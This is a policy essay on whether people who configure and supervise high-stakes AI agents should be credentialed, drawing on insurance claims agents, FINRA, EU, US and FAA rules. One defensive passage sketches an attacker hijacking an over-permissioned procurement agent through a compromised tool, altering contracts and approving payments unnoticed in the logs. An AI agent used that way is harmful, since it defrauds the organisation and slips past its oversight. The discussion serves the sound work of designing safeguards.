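# Should people who deploy and supervise powerful AI agents be individually credentialed?

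## What a credential is, and who configures and oversees AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money, with limited human direction. Insurers, banks, hospitals, software companies and government offices now use agents for work that employees used to do. For each agent, someone decides beforehand what it may do, and someone watches it work and can stop it. In many occupations where mistakes can seriously harm others, the law requires people to prove their competence before they start. Doctors and airline pilots, for example, need a licence. Hardly any laws require this of the people who set up and watch AI agents, and people disagree about whether they should.

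### A claims agent from set-up to daily running

Insurance is a good first case because every claim ends in a payment or refusal that affects someone. In July 2025 the insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia, a set of AI agents that handle claims for food spoiled when storms cut the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, which is company publicity but fairly detailed, describes seven agents that share the work on each claim. A planner opens the case, and a cyber agent handles data security. Other agents check that the policy covers spoilage, that a storm matches the claim and that nothing suggests fraud. A payout agent calculates the amount. An audit agent then summarizes the others' decisions for an employee, who decides whether to pay. The claim reaches that employee less than five minutes after the customer files it.

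Much of what can go wrong in such a system depends on choices people made before the first claim came in. The configurer is the person who makes these choices, by setting the agent's goals, permissions, tools, limits and approval points. For a claims agent, this means deciding which kinds of claim it takes and up to what amount (Nemo's threshold is AUD 500), which records it can read, whether it can send money or only propose a sum, and which cases it must hand to a person. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), divides the configurer's choices into those that set the agent's action-space, meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, and those that set its autonomy, meaning how far it can choose its own steps.

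*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives a hypothetical example of the damage a careless set-up can do. An organisation lets an agent handle purchase approvals. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Later an attacker breaks into a minor tool the agent uses and gains all of the agent's powers, including the power to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert sounds, and the audit logs look normal because every action runs under the agent's trusted identity. Even an attentive supervisor would have little chance of catching this kind of harm, but the person who configured the agent could have contained it with narrower permissions.

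The supervisor (also called the overseer) monitors an agent's work, approves or rejects its actions and can stop it. In Nemo, this is the claims employee at the end of the process, who receives a summary written by another AI agent. Whether a person in that position can catch a mistake depends a good deal on where the mistake is.

*InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of six AI models on 3,780 car, property and health claims, gives some idea of the difficulty. The models got the decision to pay or refuse right in 74 to 80% of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48 to 73%. Human claims experts who judged a sample of the same cases matched the reference decision about 97% of the time. All six models were weakest at establishing what had happened and what had caused the loss. Sometimes a model reached the correct payout despite misjudging one of the steps that should lead to it.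 A supervisor who checks only whether the final sum looks sensible will approve such a case, and the same misjudgement may cost somebody money on the next claim. The percentages do not carry over to a live system because a language model wrote the case files, the researchers put the questions to the models separately, and stronger models exist.

Checking single cases is only one part of supervision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects or halts individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies results over days or weeks and changes the system. It adds a compliance layer, in which someone enforces legal and contractual duties. Allianz has at least the first two. According to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, experienced handlers take over potential rejections in the Australian scheme,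 and management dashboards compare the AI's outputs with how claims turned out. In German pet insurance, Allianz processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025. No employee reviews those claims before payment, so preventing and correcting errors depends on the configurer's choices and later checks, rather than on a claims employee as in Nemo.

Gaube and colleagues point out that to intervene, a person needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to do something about it. A test can show that a person has the understanding, but the power comes from the deployer, the EU AI Act's term for the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Allianz is the deployer of Nemo, and the people who set Nemo's limits and approve its payments act for Allianz. The deployer decides how many claims a handler must clear in an hour and whether the handler may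 overrule the system without asking a manager.

"The configurer" may also be several people. IMDA sketches a division of labour in which senior leaders define the permitted uses and the limits on data access, product teams design and build the agent, and security staff set the baseline guardrails. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) observes that the EU AI Act assumes clearly separated roles among the humans involved, and argues that agents strain this assumption. A credential for configurers would face a similar problem, because a regulator would have to establish who set the AUD 500 threshold before testing anyone.

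### What counts as high-stakes

A mistaken payment of AUD 250 for a fridge of spoiled food does little harm. But Allianz is exploring the same design for simple car claims and property damage, and an agent that wrongly refused a claim for hospital treatment or a burnt house could do a family lasting harm. The stakes depend on how bad the result of an error would be, whether anyone can reverse the action, and whether it takes effect before a person can notice and step in.

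Under a workable definition, a setting is high-stakes if an agent's wrong action could seriously harm people's health, liberty or livelihood, or an essential service, and either nobody could readily undo the harm or it would arrive before a supervisor could react. Severity has to cover the whole run of an agent's actions, because small harms can add up to a serious one, as when an agent applies one wrong exclusion rule to thousands of storm claims overnight. The definition includes "readily" because a late remedy may not undo the harm. An appeal may overturn a refused hospital claim three months later, but by then the patient may have gone without the treatment.

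Some companies already sort an agent's work in roughly this way. Dayos, an automation firm whose practice IMDA describes, scored each type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer's approval, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, but a qualified engineer must approve it before anything happens. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes and releases of new software to live systems. The engineer's competence therefore matters most in the middle group, and Dayos itself decides who is "qualified".

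The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies are stricter, and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. If every deployer took that advice, there would be few high-stakes agents to supervise. But in the same guidance, the agencies note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and they call for a person to approve any action "where the cost of error is high" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive), such as deleting critical records.

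### The kinds of credential

A credential is any licence, certification, registration or privilege that an individual holds. Its name doesn't reliably show which of these it is. American states use the title "certified nurse aide", but the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) counts the certificate as a licence because nobody may do that job in a federally regulated nursing home without it. It is safer to classify a credential by who issues it, whether the law or the employer forbids the work without it, and whether anybody tested the holder's performance.

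| Credential | Who issues it | Is the work forbidden without it? | Did anyone test performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Government, or a board acting for it | Yes | Not always; a degree or a written examination may be enough |
| Certification | Usually a professional or industry body, sometimes a state | Not in itself, though a law or an employer may require it | Usually by an examination, which may be only written |
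| Registration | Government | Yes, but a person need only supply a name, an address and the services on offer | No |
| Privileging | The employer | Yes, for the named tasks at that employer | Depends on the employer |
| Certificate of attendance | The course provider | No | Often not; some courses end in an examination |

The table includes the last row because people easily mistake it for the second. Relias Media's *Understanding the terms*, a glossary for health care staff, notes that some groups present themselves as certifying bodies but only give out certificates for completing a course, with or without an examination. Someone who completed an afternoon's training on "responsible AI oversight" would receive this kind of certificate.

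Licensing is the most restrictive of these instruments, and Nebraska's credentialing rules, as quoted by the National Governors Association, reserve it for occupations that meet four conditions. The potential harm to the public must be serious, practitioners must work too independently to be closely supervised, the work must have clear boundaries, and it must not consist mainly of things that ordinary members of the public do anyway. People who supervise agents in high-stakes settings clearly meet the first condition. It is less clear that they meet the second and third, because most of them are employees with managers, and "supervising an AI agent" is hard to define as a distinct occupation when half an office may be doing some of it.

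Even so, lawmakers have tied individual licences to automated claims handling before. A 2012 Florida law, in the Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023), covers computer systems that settle insurance claims for mobile phones and similar devices. A licensed adjuster who is an officer of the company must certify that the system complies with the law. Unlicensed staff may enter the data, but one licensed supervisor may oversee no more than 25 of them. North Carolina has a similar certification rule, in the North Carolina General Assembly's *Claims handling for portable consumer electronic devices*. Both laws concern "preprogrammed" systems, which follow fixed rules and do not plan their own steps, and both rely on an ordinary insurance adjuster's licence. They show that a legislature can make named, licensed people responsible for approving an automated system and for its daily running,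 but not that doing so prevents errors.

### How medicine layers its credentials

A typical American hospital doctor holds three credentials. The first is a state licence, which the law requires for practising medicine; the US Supreme Court upheld that requirement in 1889. The second is board certification, which a specialist body awards in a field such as surgery or anaesthesia. The law does not generally require it, but employers value it. The third is a set of privileges, which a hospital grants to authorise a particular doctor to perform particular procedures on its premises. Two surgeons with the same licence and board certification may have different privileges at the same hospital because only one of them has done a certain operation many times.

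Each layer has a counterpart for AI agents. A state could license everyone who supervises agents in high-stakes work. A professional body could certify people to supervise agents in one field, such as health insurance claims. Or an insurer could authorise a named handler to approve an agent's decisions on household claims but not on hospital bills. The Dayos rule about qualified engineers is already an informal version of this kind of authorisation.

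Medicine also developed the kind of test that many proposals for a credential would borrow. In a simulation-based assessment, examiners score how a person handles a realistic staged case. An anaesthetist, for example, may have to treat a mannequin whose blood pressure collapses. Doctors adopted the method largely because dangerous emergencies are rare and arrive without warning, and because examiners cannot let a real patient come to harm to see whether a candidate notices. Cook and Hatala (2016) explain in *Validation of educational assessments* that simulation lets examiners give every candidate the same conditions and deliberately choose uncommon illnesses or risky tasks. They cite a 2013 review that found more than 400 studies of such assessments, with serious and frequent shortcomings in the evidence for their validity. For a claims supervisor, the equivalent would be a staged queue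 of claims in which the agent at some point applies the wrong exclusion. The examiner would record whether the candidate stops the error and how many sound claims the candidate delays.

### The question and the three positions

The question is whether a person should have to pass an individual competence assessment, and hold a current credential based on it, before configuring or supervising an AI agent in a high-stakes setting. Registration or a certificate of attendance would not meet this requirement, because a person can get either without showing any skill.

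One position is that an outside body should test everyone who configures or supervises powerful AI agents, and that nobody should do the work without passing. A second is that competence should be left to employers, who would answer for the results and decide how to train, test and authorise their staff. A third is that individual skill is the wrong target, and regulators should concentrate on the system: what the agent can do, how its controls work, and how the deployer organises the people around it.

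Much of the disagreement is over facts. The case for credentialing individuals is much stronger if some people are reliably better than others at catching an agent's errors and a test can identify them at an acceptable cost. It is much weaker if the differences between people are small compared with the differences between systems, or if the skill fades within months of the test.

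## The case for requiring an individual credential

Two published proposals come closest to the view that an outside body should test people before they work with powerful AI. One covers anyone who uses such a system, and the other covers the engineers who build it. Neither was designed for people who configure and supervise agents, so parts of each argument may not apply to them. The nearest existing precedent is a rule for the people behind automated share trading.

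### Qualifying users as the military does

The proposal about users comes from *What We Can Learn About Regulating AI from the Military* (2023), an opinion piece for TIME by Emelia Probasco and Dewey Murdick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. They observe that the American military entrusts very powerful weapons to hundreds of thousands of people, most of them under 30 and many of them novices. The military contains the risk by regulating the technology, its users and their units together.

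Depending on the task, a sailor must complete courses, an apprenticeship and an oral examination before driving a ship or firing a weapon, and sometimes before doing maintenance. The requirements depend on how complicated and lethal the system is and how much the person may decide alone. Because qualified people still get tired, bored or stressed, the military adds checklists and standard procedures. It also qualifies groups, so an aircraft carrier's crew and pilots must qualify together. Some decisions are reserved for particular ranks. For example, an officer with authority to release weapons must still ask the ship's captain before launching certain types.

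A regime like this might require an insurance claims handler to pass a further examination before moving from household claims to hospital bills, and let only a named manager raise the agent's payment limit. For the most dangerous uses, Probasco and Murdick would also give each user a personal identifier, like a doctor's provider number, so that courts and professional bodies could trace misuse.

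They admit that qualifications would keep some people away from useful tools, add bureaucracy and perhaps differ between jurisdictions, and that a determined criminal might get round them. They reply that without qualifications, governments would have to rely entirely on regulating the engineering, which would also be slow and would never be enough by itself.

This is an argument by analogy, and the article gives no figures on accidents with and without qualified crews. The military also has unusual power to enforce such rules, as Probasco and Murdick acknowledge. And because it uses examinations, checklists, unit tests and ranks together, we cannot tell from its record how much the individual examination contributes. Probasco and Murdick recommend starting by collecting AI incidents and running several pilot schemes, which would begin to supply the missing evidence.

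### From harm to outsiders to the right to refuse

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, develops the argument in more detail in *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023) and *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). Sharma wants the United States to require a licence for building commercial AI products. Engineers would need an accredited education and would have to follow technical and ethical standards. A licensing board could fine, suspend or expel engineers who violated them.

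The proposal covers people who build AI, so it would not apply to a claims handler who approves an agent's payments. It might apply to some people who configure models, because Sharma thinks AI engineering probably includes that work, though the board would decide. When the security expert Bruce Schneier discussed the idea in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), a reader, Adrian Gropper, suggested applying it to people who use AI on others' behalf. Doctors are a better model for supervisors than engineers are because, as Gropper pointed out, they hold individual credentials for applying drug companies' products to particular patients.

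Sharma's argument begins with the risk to people outside the contract. A city that orders a bridge may not insist on enough caution, because its citizens are the ones on it if it collapses. The same is true of an insurer that uses an AI agent, and its incentive can be worse, because it keeps the money when it wrongly refuses a hospital claim unless somebody appeals. Professionals in many fields owe certain third parties a legal duty that a contract with their client cannot remove.

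The people at risk also have little means of judging who is competent. Sharma gives the example of the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced within months of the outbreak of Covid-19. One review examined 62 models for diagnosis or prognosis and found none fit for clinical use, yet some hospitals were already using such tools. A claimant is in a weaker position than a hospital because they have neither chosen nor met the person who supervises the insurer's agent. The insurer, however, sees a handler's decisions every day and can compare them with how the claims turned out, so it could judge competence quite well if it wanted to.

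An employer may not want to train its staff, or may not get round to it. Training takes the employer's money and time, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders. In an example from Sharma's article, the US Government Accountability Office found that the FBI had run tens of thousands of face-recognition searches, although only 5% of the 200 staff with access had completed the training. A false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. This example covers only one agency, and completing a course is not the same as passing a test. Still, the training existed and the FBI let people search without it. A rule that barred untrained staff would have kept about 190 of the 200 off the system.

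The argument so far would equally support fining the employer or making it pay for the harm. An individual credential adds a named person who has a reason to refuse a bad order, because obeying could mean losing the credential. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently. A licence would likewise give an engineer what Sharma calls "the trump card on development decisions". If a manager doubled a claims supervisor's hourly quota, the supervisor could answer that the professional standard forbids approving payments at that speed. Any replacement the manager brought in would also need a licence, and would risk losing it by agreeing.

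A credential could also settle who is responsible when many people contributed to the work. In 1981 a walkway collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The main engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that a colleague in charge of that part would catch any mistake. The engineer later argued that each team member was responsible for their own portion. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee held instead that whoever seals the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would apply this rule to whoever gives final approval to an AI product. For an agent, one licensed person would sign off on the permissions, limits and approval points, even if product staff, security staff and executives had each chosen some of them.

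A licence would also change the legal liability of the person who holds it. American courts have generally refused to hear malpractice claims against programmers, partly because no state licenses them. Once a profession has licences and binding standards, people it harms can sue its members for malpractice. Its members also gain some protection, because courts judge them by the accepted practice of their peers, and a bad outcome alone does not prove negligence.

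A supervisor's right to refuse an order offers little protection if the credentialing board is weak. Sharma concedes that state medical boards are understaffed and often fail to enforce their standards, and proposes better funding, more lay members and enforcement by a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. The standard must also be specific. A maximum number of high-value approvals per hour might help a supervisor resist a quota, but "supervise with due care" will not. Schneier could see the appeal of licensing AI engineers, but doubted that it was feasible.

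### The American rule for trading algorithms

Since 30 January 2017, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has required some people who work on automated share trading in the United States to hold a similar credential. FINRA is a private body that regulates brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It calls the requirement "registration", but the requirement works as a licence because a person must pass an examination before doing the work.

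Before the rule, someone who traded shares by hand had to register and pass an examination, but someone who wrote a program to make the same trades did not. FINRA's *Registration of Associated Persons Who Develop Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2015), which asked the industry for comments, listed problems FINRA had seen. Some algorithms sent markets too many messages or did not check that orders were accurate. Others made wash sales, in which the same party is effectively both buyer and seller, or failed to mark short sales as the law requires. FINRA believed that better education in securities law could have prevented some of these problems. Schulte Roth & Zabel's *The New FINRA Registration Requirement* (2016) noted that the developers had faced no examination or continuing education, and had largely escaped FINRA's inspections.

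FINRA's rule covers systems that generate, split or cancel orders by themselves, but not systems that only suggest trades or routers that pass on each customer's order whole. This is close to the distinction between an AI agent and a chatbot that gives advice. FINRA's final proposal in the Federal Register (2016) and the SEC's approval order (2016) explain which people at a firm must register.

| Person at the trading firm | Must they register? | Nearest counterpart for an AI agent |
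|---|---|---|
| Head trader who decides what the strategy should do | Yes | Manager who sets the agent's goals and limits |
| Lead developer who directs the building of it | Yes | Lead configurer |
| Junior programmer who codes to instructions | No | Employee who enters settings that someone else chose |
| Technology chief who does not direct the work day to day | No | Senior executive |
| Technician who connects the finished program to the firm's systems | No | Technician who installs the agent |
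| Person who directs an outside company building a custom algorithm | Yes | Manager who commissions an agent from a vendor |
| Person who monitors an algorithm bought off the shelf | Yes, under an older rule for traders | Supervisor |

FINRA dealt with shared responsibility by requiring only those "primarily responsible" to register and leaving each firm to identify them. A committee may devise a strategy as long as one registered person is responsible for defining what the strategy must do. The rule also covers significant changes to a strategy. Switching to a different data supplier generally does not qualify, but changing the index that a strategy follows does. According to Mondaq's *FINRA to Expand Registration Requirements for Developers of Algorithmic Trading Strategies*, ordering an adjustment to a strategy's parameters also qualifies. By that standard, a registered person would have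 to take responsibility for raising the AUD 500 threshold in Allianz's claims system.

FINRA's registration rule exempts technicians, whose mistakes are a known cause of disasters. In August 2012 the brokerage firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC later found that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. FINRA's rule would probably not have required that technician to register, and an examination in securities law would hardly have prevented the mistake.

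FINRA considered using another examination or writing a new one for algorithm developers, but decided that the securities traders' examination suited them best. According to FINRA's *Series 57*, this examination measures whether a candidate has the knowledge that an entry-level securities trader needs. Candidates must also pass the more general Securities Industry Essentials exam and later keep up continuing education. Developers therefore show mainly that they know the rules of the market, and nobody tests whether they can find a fault in an algorithm or stop one that is out of control.

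### What the industry objected to

Six letters answered FINRA's first request for comments, and three broadly supported its aim. The trading firm Susquehanna International Group objected most directly, predicting that registration would deter well-qualified developers, so that less able people would build the algorithms and markets would become less stable. It considered robust controls in the systems themselves the most effective protection, and suggested training technology staff without registering them and having registered colleagues chaperone them. FINRA replied that an algorithm can run exactly as its developers intended and still break the law if nobody built the legal limits into the design. That is a good reason for developers to know the law but a weaker reason to require an outside examination, since a firm can teach the law too, and FINRA simply asserted that in-house training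 was no substitute.

The FIA Principal Traders Group, a trade association, supported registration but wanted firms to have a choice of examinations. It warned that a requirement with little relation to a person's job makes hiring harder. Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, thought the rule should focus more on firms, starting with those that could move the market most. He also suggested a pilot or an expiry date because the technology was changing fast. FINRA rejected both ideas and said regular reviews would keep the examination up to date.

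FINRA had also asked how many people the rule would affect and what it would cost, but nobody gave an estimate. The SEC then received one letter, which supported the rule, and approved it in April 2016, reasoning that better education "may reduce" the misconduct. Neither body said how it would check whether it did, and there does not seem to be a published study comparing violations before and after 2017. Such a study would be hard to do well because FINRA launched the rule as one of seven initiatives on automated trading and market structure, which makes its effect difficult to isolate. The rule also applied only to FINRA's member firms, as National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule Amendment Requiring Registration* pointed out, so some proprietary trading firms were not covered.

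The requirement still appears to be in force. In 2018 FINRA moved it into the rule now published as *1220. Registration Categories*, and it was still offering the Series 57 exam in 2026. So regulators can define a credential for the people responsible for an automated system, and an industry can operate under it for years. It is unknown whether the requirement has made trading safer.

### Britain and Germany

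In Britain, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, as amended after the financial crisis, requires a financial firm to take reasonable care that nobody performs certain functions without a certificate from the firm itself. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's rules, these functions include approving the deployment of a trading algorithm or a material change to one, and having significant responsibility for monitoring whether algorithms comply with the firm's obligations.

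The firm must satisfy itself that the person is fit and proper for the role, based on qualifications, training, competence and character, and renew the certificate every year. There is no national examination, and the regulator does not approve each person, though it can ban someone from the industry. The law thus makes privileging compulsory. The regime identifies the people responsible, but the firm that wants to run the algorithm also decides whether they are good enough. In 2025 the Treasury proposed removing the regime from statute and leaving it to the regulators' rules.

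Germany itself sets the qualifications for people who supervise driverless vehicles. A 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act allows these vehicles in approved areas if a human "technical supervisor" can switch them off and authorise manoeuvres. For example, if a delivery van blocks the road, the vehicle may stop and propose a way round, which the supervisor then allows or refuses. This decision is much like approving an agent's proposed action. A 2022 ordinance requires the supervisor to have a driving licence for that class of vehicle and either an engineering degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in a relevant field, such as vehicle or electrical engineering. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs the service, is responsible to the authorities for making sure that the supervisor meets these conditions.

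Neither country requires a candidate to handle a staged failure. A German supervisor may have earned the engineering degree twenty years ago and never practised deciding from a camera image whether a lane is clear.

### What there is to examine

The most serious objection is that AI oversight has no agreed body of knowledge. Surgeons and structural engineers can be tested because their professions largely agree on the right answers. Another reader of Schneier's post, Petri Aukia, argued that licensing works in slow-moving fields that have reached consensus, but that in a fast-moving field it means teaching and testing skills people no longer use. The legal scholar Bryan Choi, who has explored treating software developers as professionals, doubts for similar reasons that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers.

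Sharma answers that professions build their standards over time, beginning with crude rules against the worst practices. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. Thousands of experts spent six years on psychiatry's diagnostic manual, with reviews, field tests and public comment. Sharma calls the existing standards for AI engineering "threadbare" by comparison, and sees this as a reason to organise the profession so that it produces better ones.

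That is a fair reason to found a professional body. It is a less convincing reason to bar people from working now, because a candidate who fails an exam whose questions have no settled answers loses a job over the examiner's opinion. The certificates in AI governance that companies already sell do not show that a consensus exists.

FINRA's approach avoids much of the difficulty. It examined developers on the securities law that their programs had to obey, which did not require a science of safe algorithms. Most high-stakes settings have a comparable body of rules and knowledge. An examiner could ask a health insurance supervisor which treatments a policy covers, what evidence a refusal requires, which actions the agent may not take alone and how to stop it. The examiner could also give the candidate a staged queue of claims and check whether they catch the agent's error, which requires no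 general theory of oversight.

A claims handler and a hospital pharmacist might both need to know that an AI agent can give a fluent explanation for a wrong action, but most of the knowledge each needs to catch an error is specific to insurance or pharmacy. This favours credentials tied to a particular field, and perhaps to a particular kind of agent, over a single licence in "AI oversight".

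## The case for leaving competence to the employer

Even a test written for health insurance would miss much of what the supervisor of a particular agent needs to know. The employee who approves payments in Allianz's Nemo should know what the audit agent's summary tends to leave out and which storm claims the other agents get wrong. Another insurer's agents would make different omissions and errors, and either insurer's agents could change when a supplier replaced the underlying model. The employer can keep up with such changes better than a national board that revises its examination once a year, because it sees the agents' mistakes, knows what they cost, and can test its staff again in the week after an update.

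The employer also controls whether competent people have the conditions to do their jobs well. Suppose an insurer's claims handler approves a wrongful refusal because a manager allows twenty seconds per claim. A licensing board could discipline the handler, but the next handler would have the same time limit. If the insurer is held responsible for the refusal, it has a reason to allow more time, and it cannot use the handler's certificate as a defense.

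This position is compatible with strict law. A legislature can require employers to use competent people, and punish those that don't, while letting each employer decide how to train and test people. The European Union and the US government have taken roughly this approach to AI, and the US aviation regulator has proposed it for drones.

### What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

The European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out the AI Act's rules for deployers, requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act does not require these people to pass a test, hold a diploma or appear on a register. What is "necessary" depends on the system, although Article 14(4) lists things an overseer must be able to do. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer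 free to organise its own staff and resources when carrying out the oversight measures that the system's provider specifies.

An examiner could check whether people have the competence and training that Article 26 requires, but only the employer can give them authority and support. The requirement therefore fits the case for leaving competence to the employer fairly well. However, it covers only the people assigned to oversight. The configurer who sets an agent's payment limit comes under a more general duty to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" so that the organisation follows the provider's instructions.

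Other parts of the article would help an inspector judge whether an employer chose well. The deployer must monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, report serious incidents immediately and cooperate with the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them. An inspector could use those logs to see how quickly a supervisor approved each case and how often the supervisor overruled the agent. But a patient who sues two years after an insurer refused treatment may find the record of who approved the refusal no longer exists, unless another law required the insurer to keep it.

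Article 4 sets a separate duty on "AI literacy", the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. The duty covers every AI system, not only high-risk ones, and extends to contractors who operate a system for the deployer. The EU weakened it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the old and new wording together. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual.

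An insurer that runs a suitable course for its claims handlers would therefore probably comply even if one of them learned nothing from it. That seems reasonable for ordinary office software, since nobody needs proven competence to let an AI tool draft an email. The rule would be weak for someone who approves hospital claims, and Article 26(2), if it applies, matters much more for them.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act does not yet require companies to assign competent supervisors to high-risk AI systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus postponed the duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems on the EU market before the new date will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An agent that a company buys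 in 2027 could therefore run for years without the company having a legal duty under Article 26 to assign competent supervisors. How often that happens will depend on whether regulators treat replacing an agent's underlying model as a substantial modification.

Even then, some high-stakes agents may remain outside the rule. For private life and health insurance, Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing but not claims handling. An agent that refuses hospital claims for a private insurer may therefore fall outside Article 26, though one that decides eligibility for public health benefits would probably be covered.

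### American agencies must assess their operators

The US government has a somewhat more demanding rule for its own agencies. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for the federal government, issued memo M-25-21 on the use of AI, replacing a memo from the Biden administration. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) describes how both administrations set minimum risk-management practices that agencies must have in place before they use AI.

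The current memo applies these practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. OMB lists many uses that it presumes are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, controlling health-insurance costs, deciding on public benefits and directing the movement of robots that could injure someone. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. For each high-impact use, the agency must ensure "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" for the people who operate the AI, so that they can interpret its output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should be specific to the system and how the agency uses it.

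The memo thus requires some assessment, which Article 26 does not. But each agency decides how often to train its operators, and OMB set no pass mark or format for the assessment. A department could meet the requirement by testing operators on a staged queue of benefit claims containing the agent's typical errors, or arguably by giving them ten multiple-choice questions at the end of a video.

One of the memo's definitions supports leaving the test to the organisation. OMB counts an update as a "significant modification" if it changes the AI's impact so much that earlier evaluations, training or documentation would mislead the people who use or oversee it. Such an update can therefore make a supervisor less competent overnight. The agency will know when it has installed one, but an outside examining body usually will not.

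For private organisations, the closest American equivalent is advice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurement and technology standards. Its AI Risk Management Framework includes an outcome called MAP 3.4, under which an organisation defines, assesses and documents how it ensures that operators are proficient. One suggestion in the companion playbook, which myctrl.tools' *MAP-3.4* reproduces, is to develop "certification procedures for operating AI systems within defined contexts of use", along with information about what lies beyond those limits. An insurer that did this for its claims handlers would in effect be privileging them.

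The playbook also supports relying on people's knowledge of their field. Doctors who use an AI system in a hospital bring medical expertise and probably won't need to understand machine learning. NIST's additional guidance on generative AI, listed in myctrl.tools' *MAP-3*, suggests certification programmes that test people's proficiency in managing the technology's risks, and suggests keeping tests of the person separate from tests of the AI. Otherwise a company might credit its supervisors for a low error rate that is due to a good agent, and find this out only when the agent gets worse.

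NIST describes the playbook as voluntary and tells organisations they can use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. It is revising the framework and will update the playbook afterwards. The advice shows that employer-issued credentials are a respectable idea, but it gives nobody outside the company a way to require them.

### Licensing the drone company instead of the pilot

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed to go further and replace an individual licence with the employer's judgement. Under Part 107, its existing rule for small drones, the person in charge of a commercial flight needs a remote pilot certificate, which first-time applicants normally earn by passing a knowledge test. The drone generally has to stay within sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new rule, Part 108, for flights beyond visual line of sight, such as parcel deliveries across a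 town. Mondaq's *FAA Proposes New Rule to Normalize Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* says the proposal does not require a pilot certificate.

According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, each company would appoint an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety and for making sure that staff have the right training. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and step in when necessary. Neither job would require an FAA certificate. These jobs resemble those of a manager responsible for an AI agent and a supervisor who watches it work.

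The reason for the change is automation. Juan Plaza argues in *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* (Commercial UAV News, 2025) that when thousands of small drones share the sky, software has to predict close calls and change course by itself, and a human pilot would only delay the decision. If he is right, a piloting test would measure a skill that flight coordinators seldom use. Similarly, a test of claims handling may measure a skill seldom used by a supervisor whose agent settles most cases before anybody sees them.

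The FAA would still oversee the companies. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) calls the proposal a "corporate responsibility model" and describes two levels of permission. A company that delivers parcels of modest weight with up to 100 active drones, away from the densest areas, would need an operating permit. A company with heavier drones, a larger fleet or flights over a city centre would need an operating certificate, which requires a safety management system and a training programme that the FAA accepts. Companies at both levels would have to record their staff's training and the names of the people assigned to each flight, and report losses of control and any flight that causes more than $500 of damage. The FAA could suspend or withdraw a company's permission if its staff did not meet requirements.

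In effect, the FAA would replace the pilot's licence with a licence for the company. The Transportation Security Administration would still run background checks on supervisors and coordinators, which can include fingerprints and criminal records. By contrast, an insurer that wants to automate its hospital claims may need a licence to sell insurance, but before it switches on an AI agent, it generally does not have to show a regulator how it trains the agent's supervisors. Someone who cites Part 108 as a reason to leave competence to employers should therefore accept that employers would also need a regulator's permission.

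Plaza worries that the proposal amounts to self-regulation, and compares it to the light regulation of banks before the 2008 crisis. Pilots' organisations also objected. Their main complaint was that drones would have the right of way over some crewed aircraft, but Daleo reports in *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* that they also criticised the relaxed training and oversight of drone operators. The FAA received more than a million comments on the proposal.

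The rule was not final as of early December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the White House had been reviewing it since 10 July and that the FAA had a legal deadline of 7 December to issue it. Nobody can yet say whether companies that choose their own flight coordinators have more accidents than companies that use certified pilots. For now, Part 108 is evidence of what one safety regulator considers sensible and how much it wants from companies in exchange.

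### Certificates that employers can buy

An employer that does not want to write its own test can ask staff to earn a commercial certificate. As of 2025, several organisations sell certificates that sound relevant.

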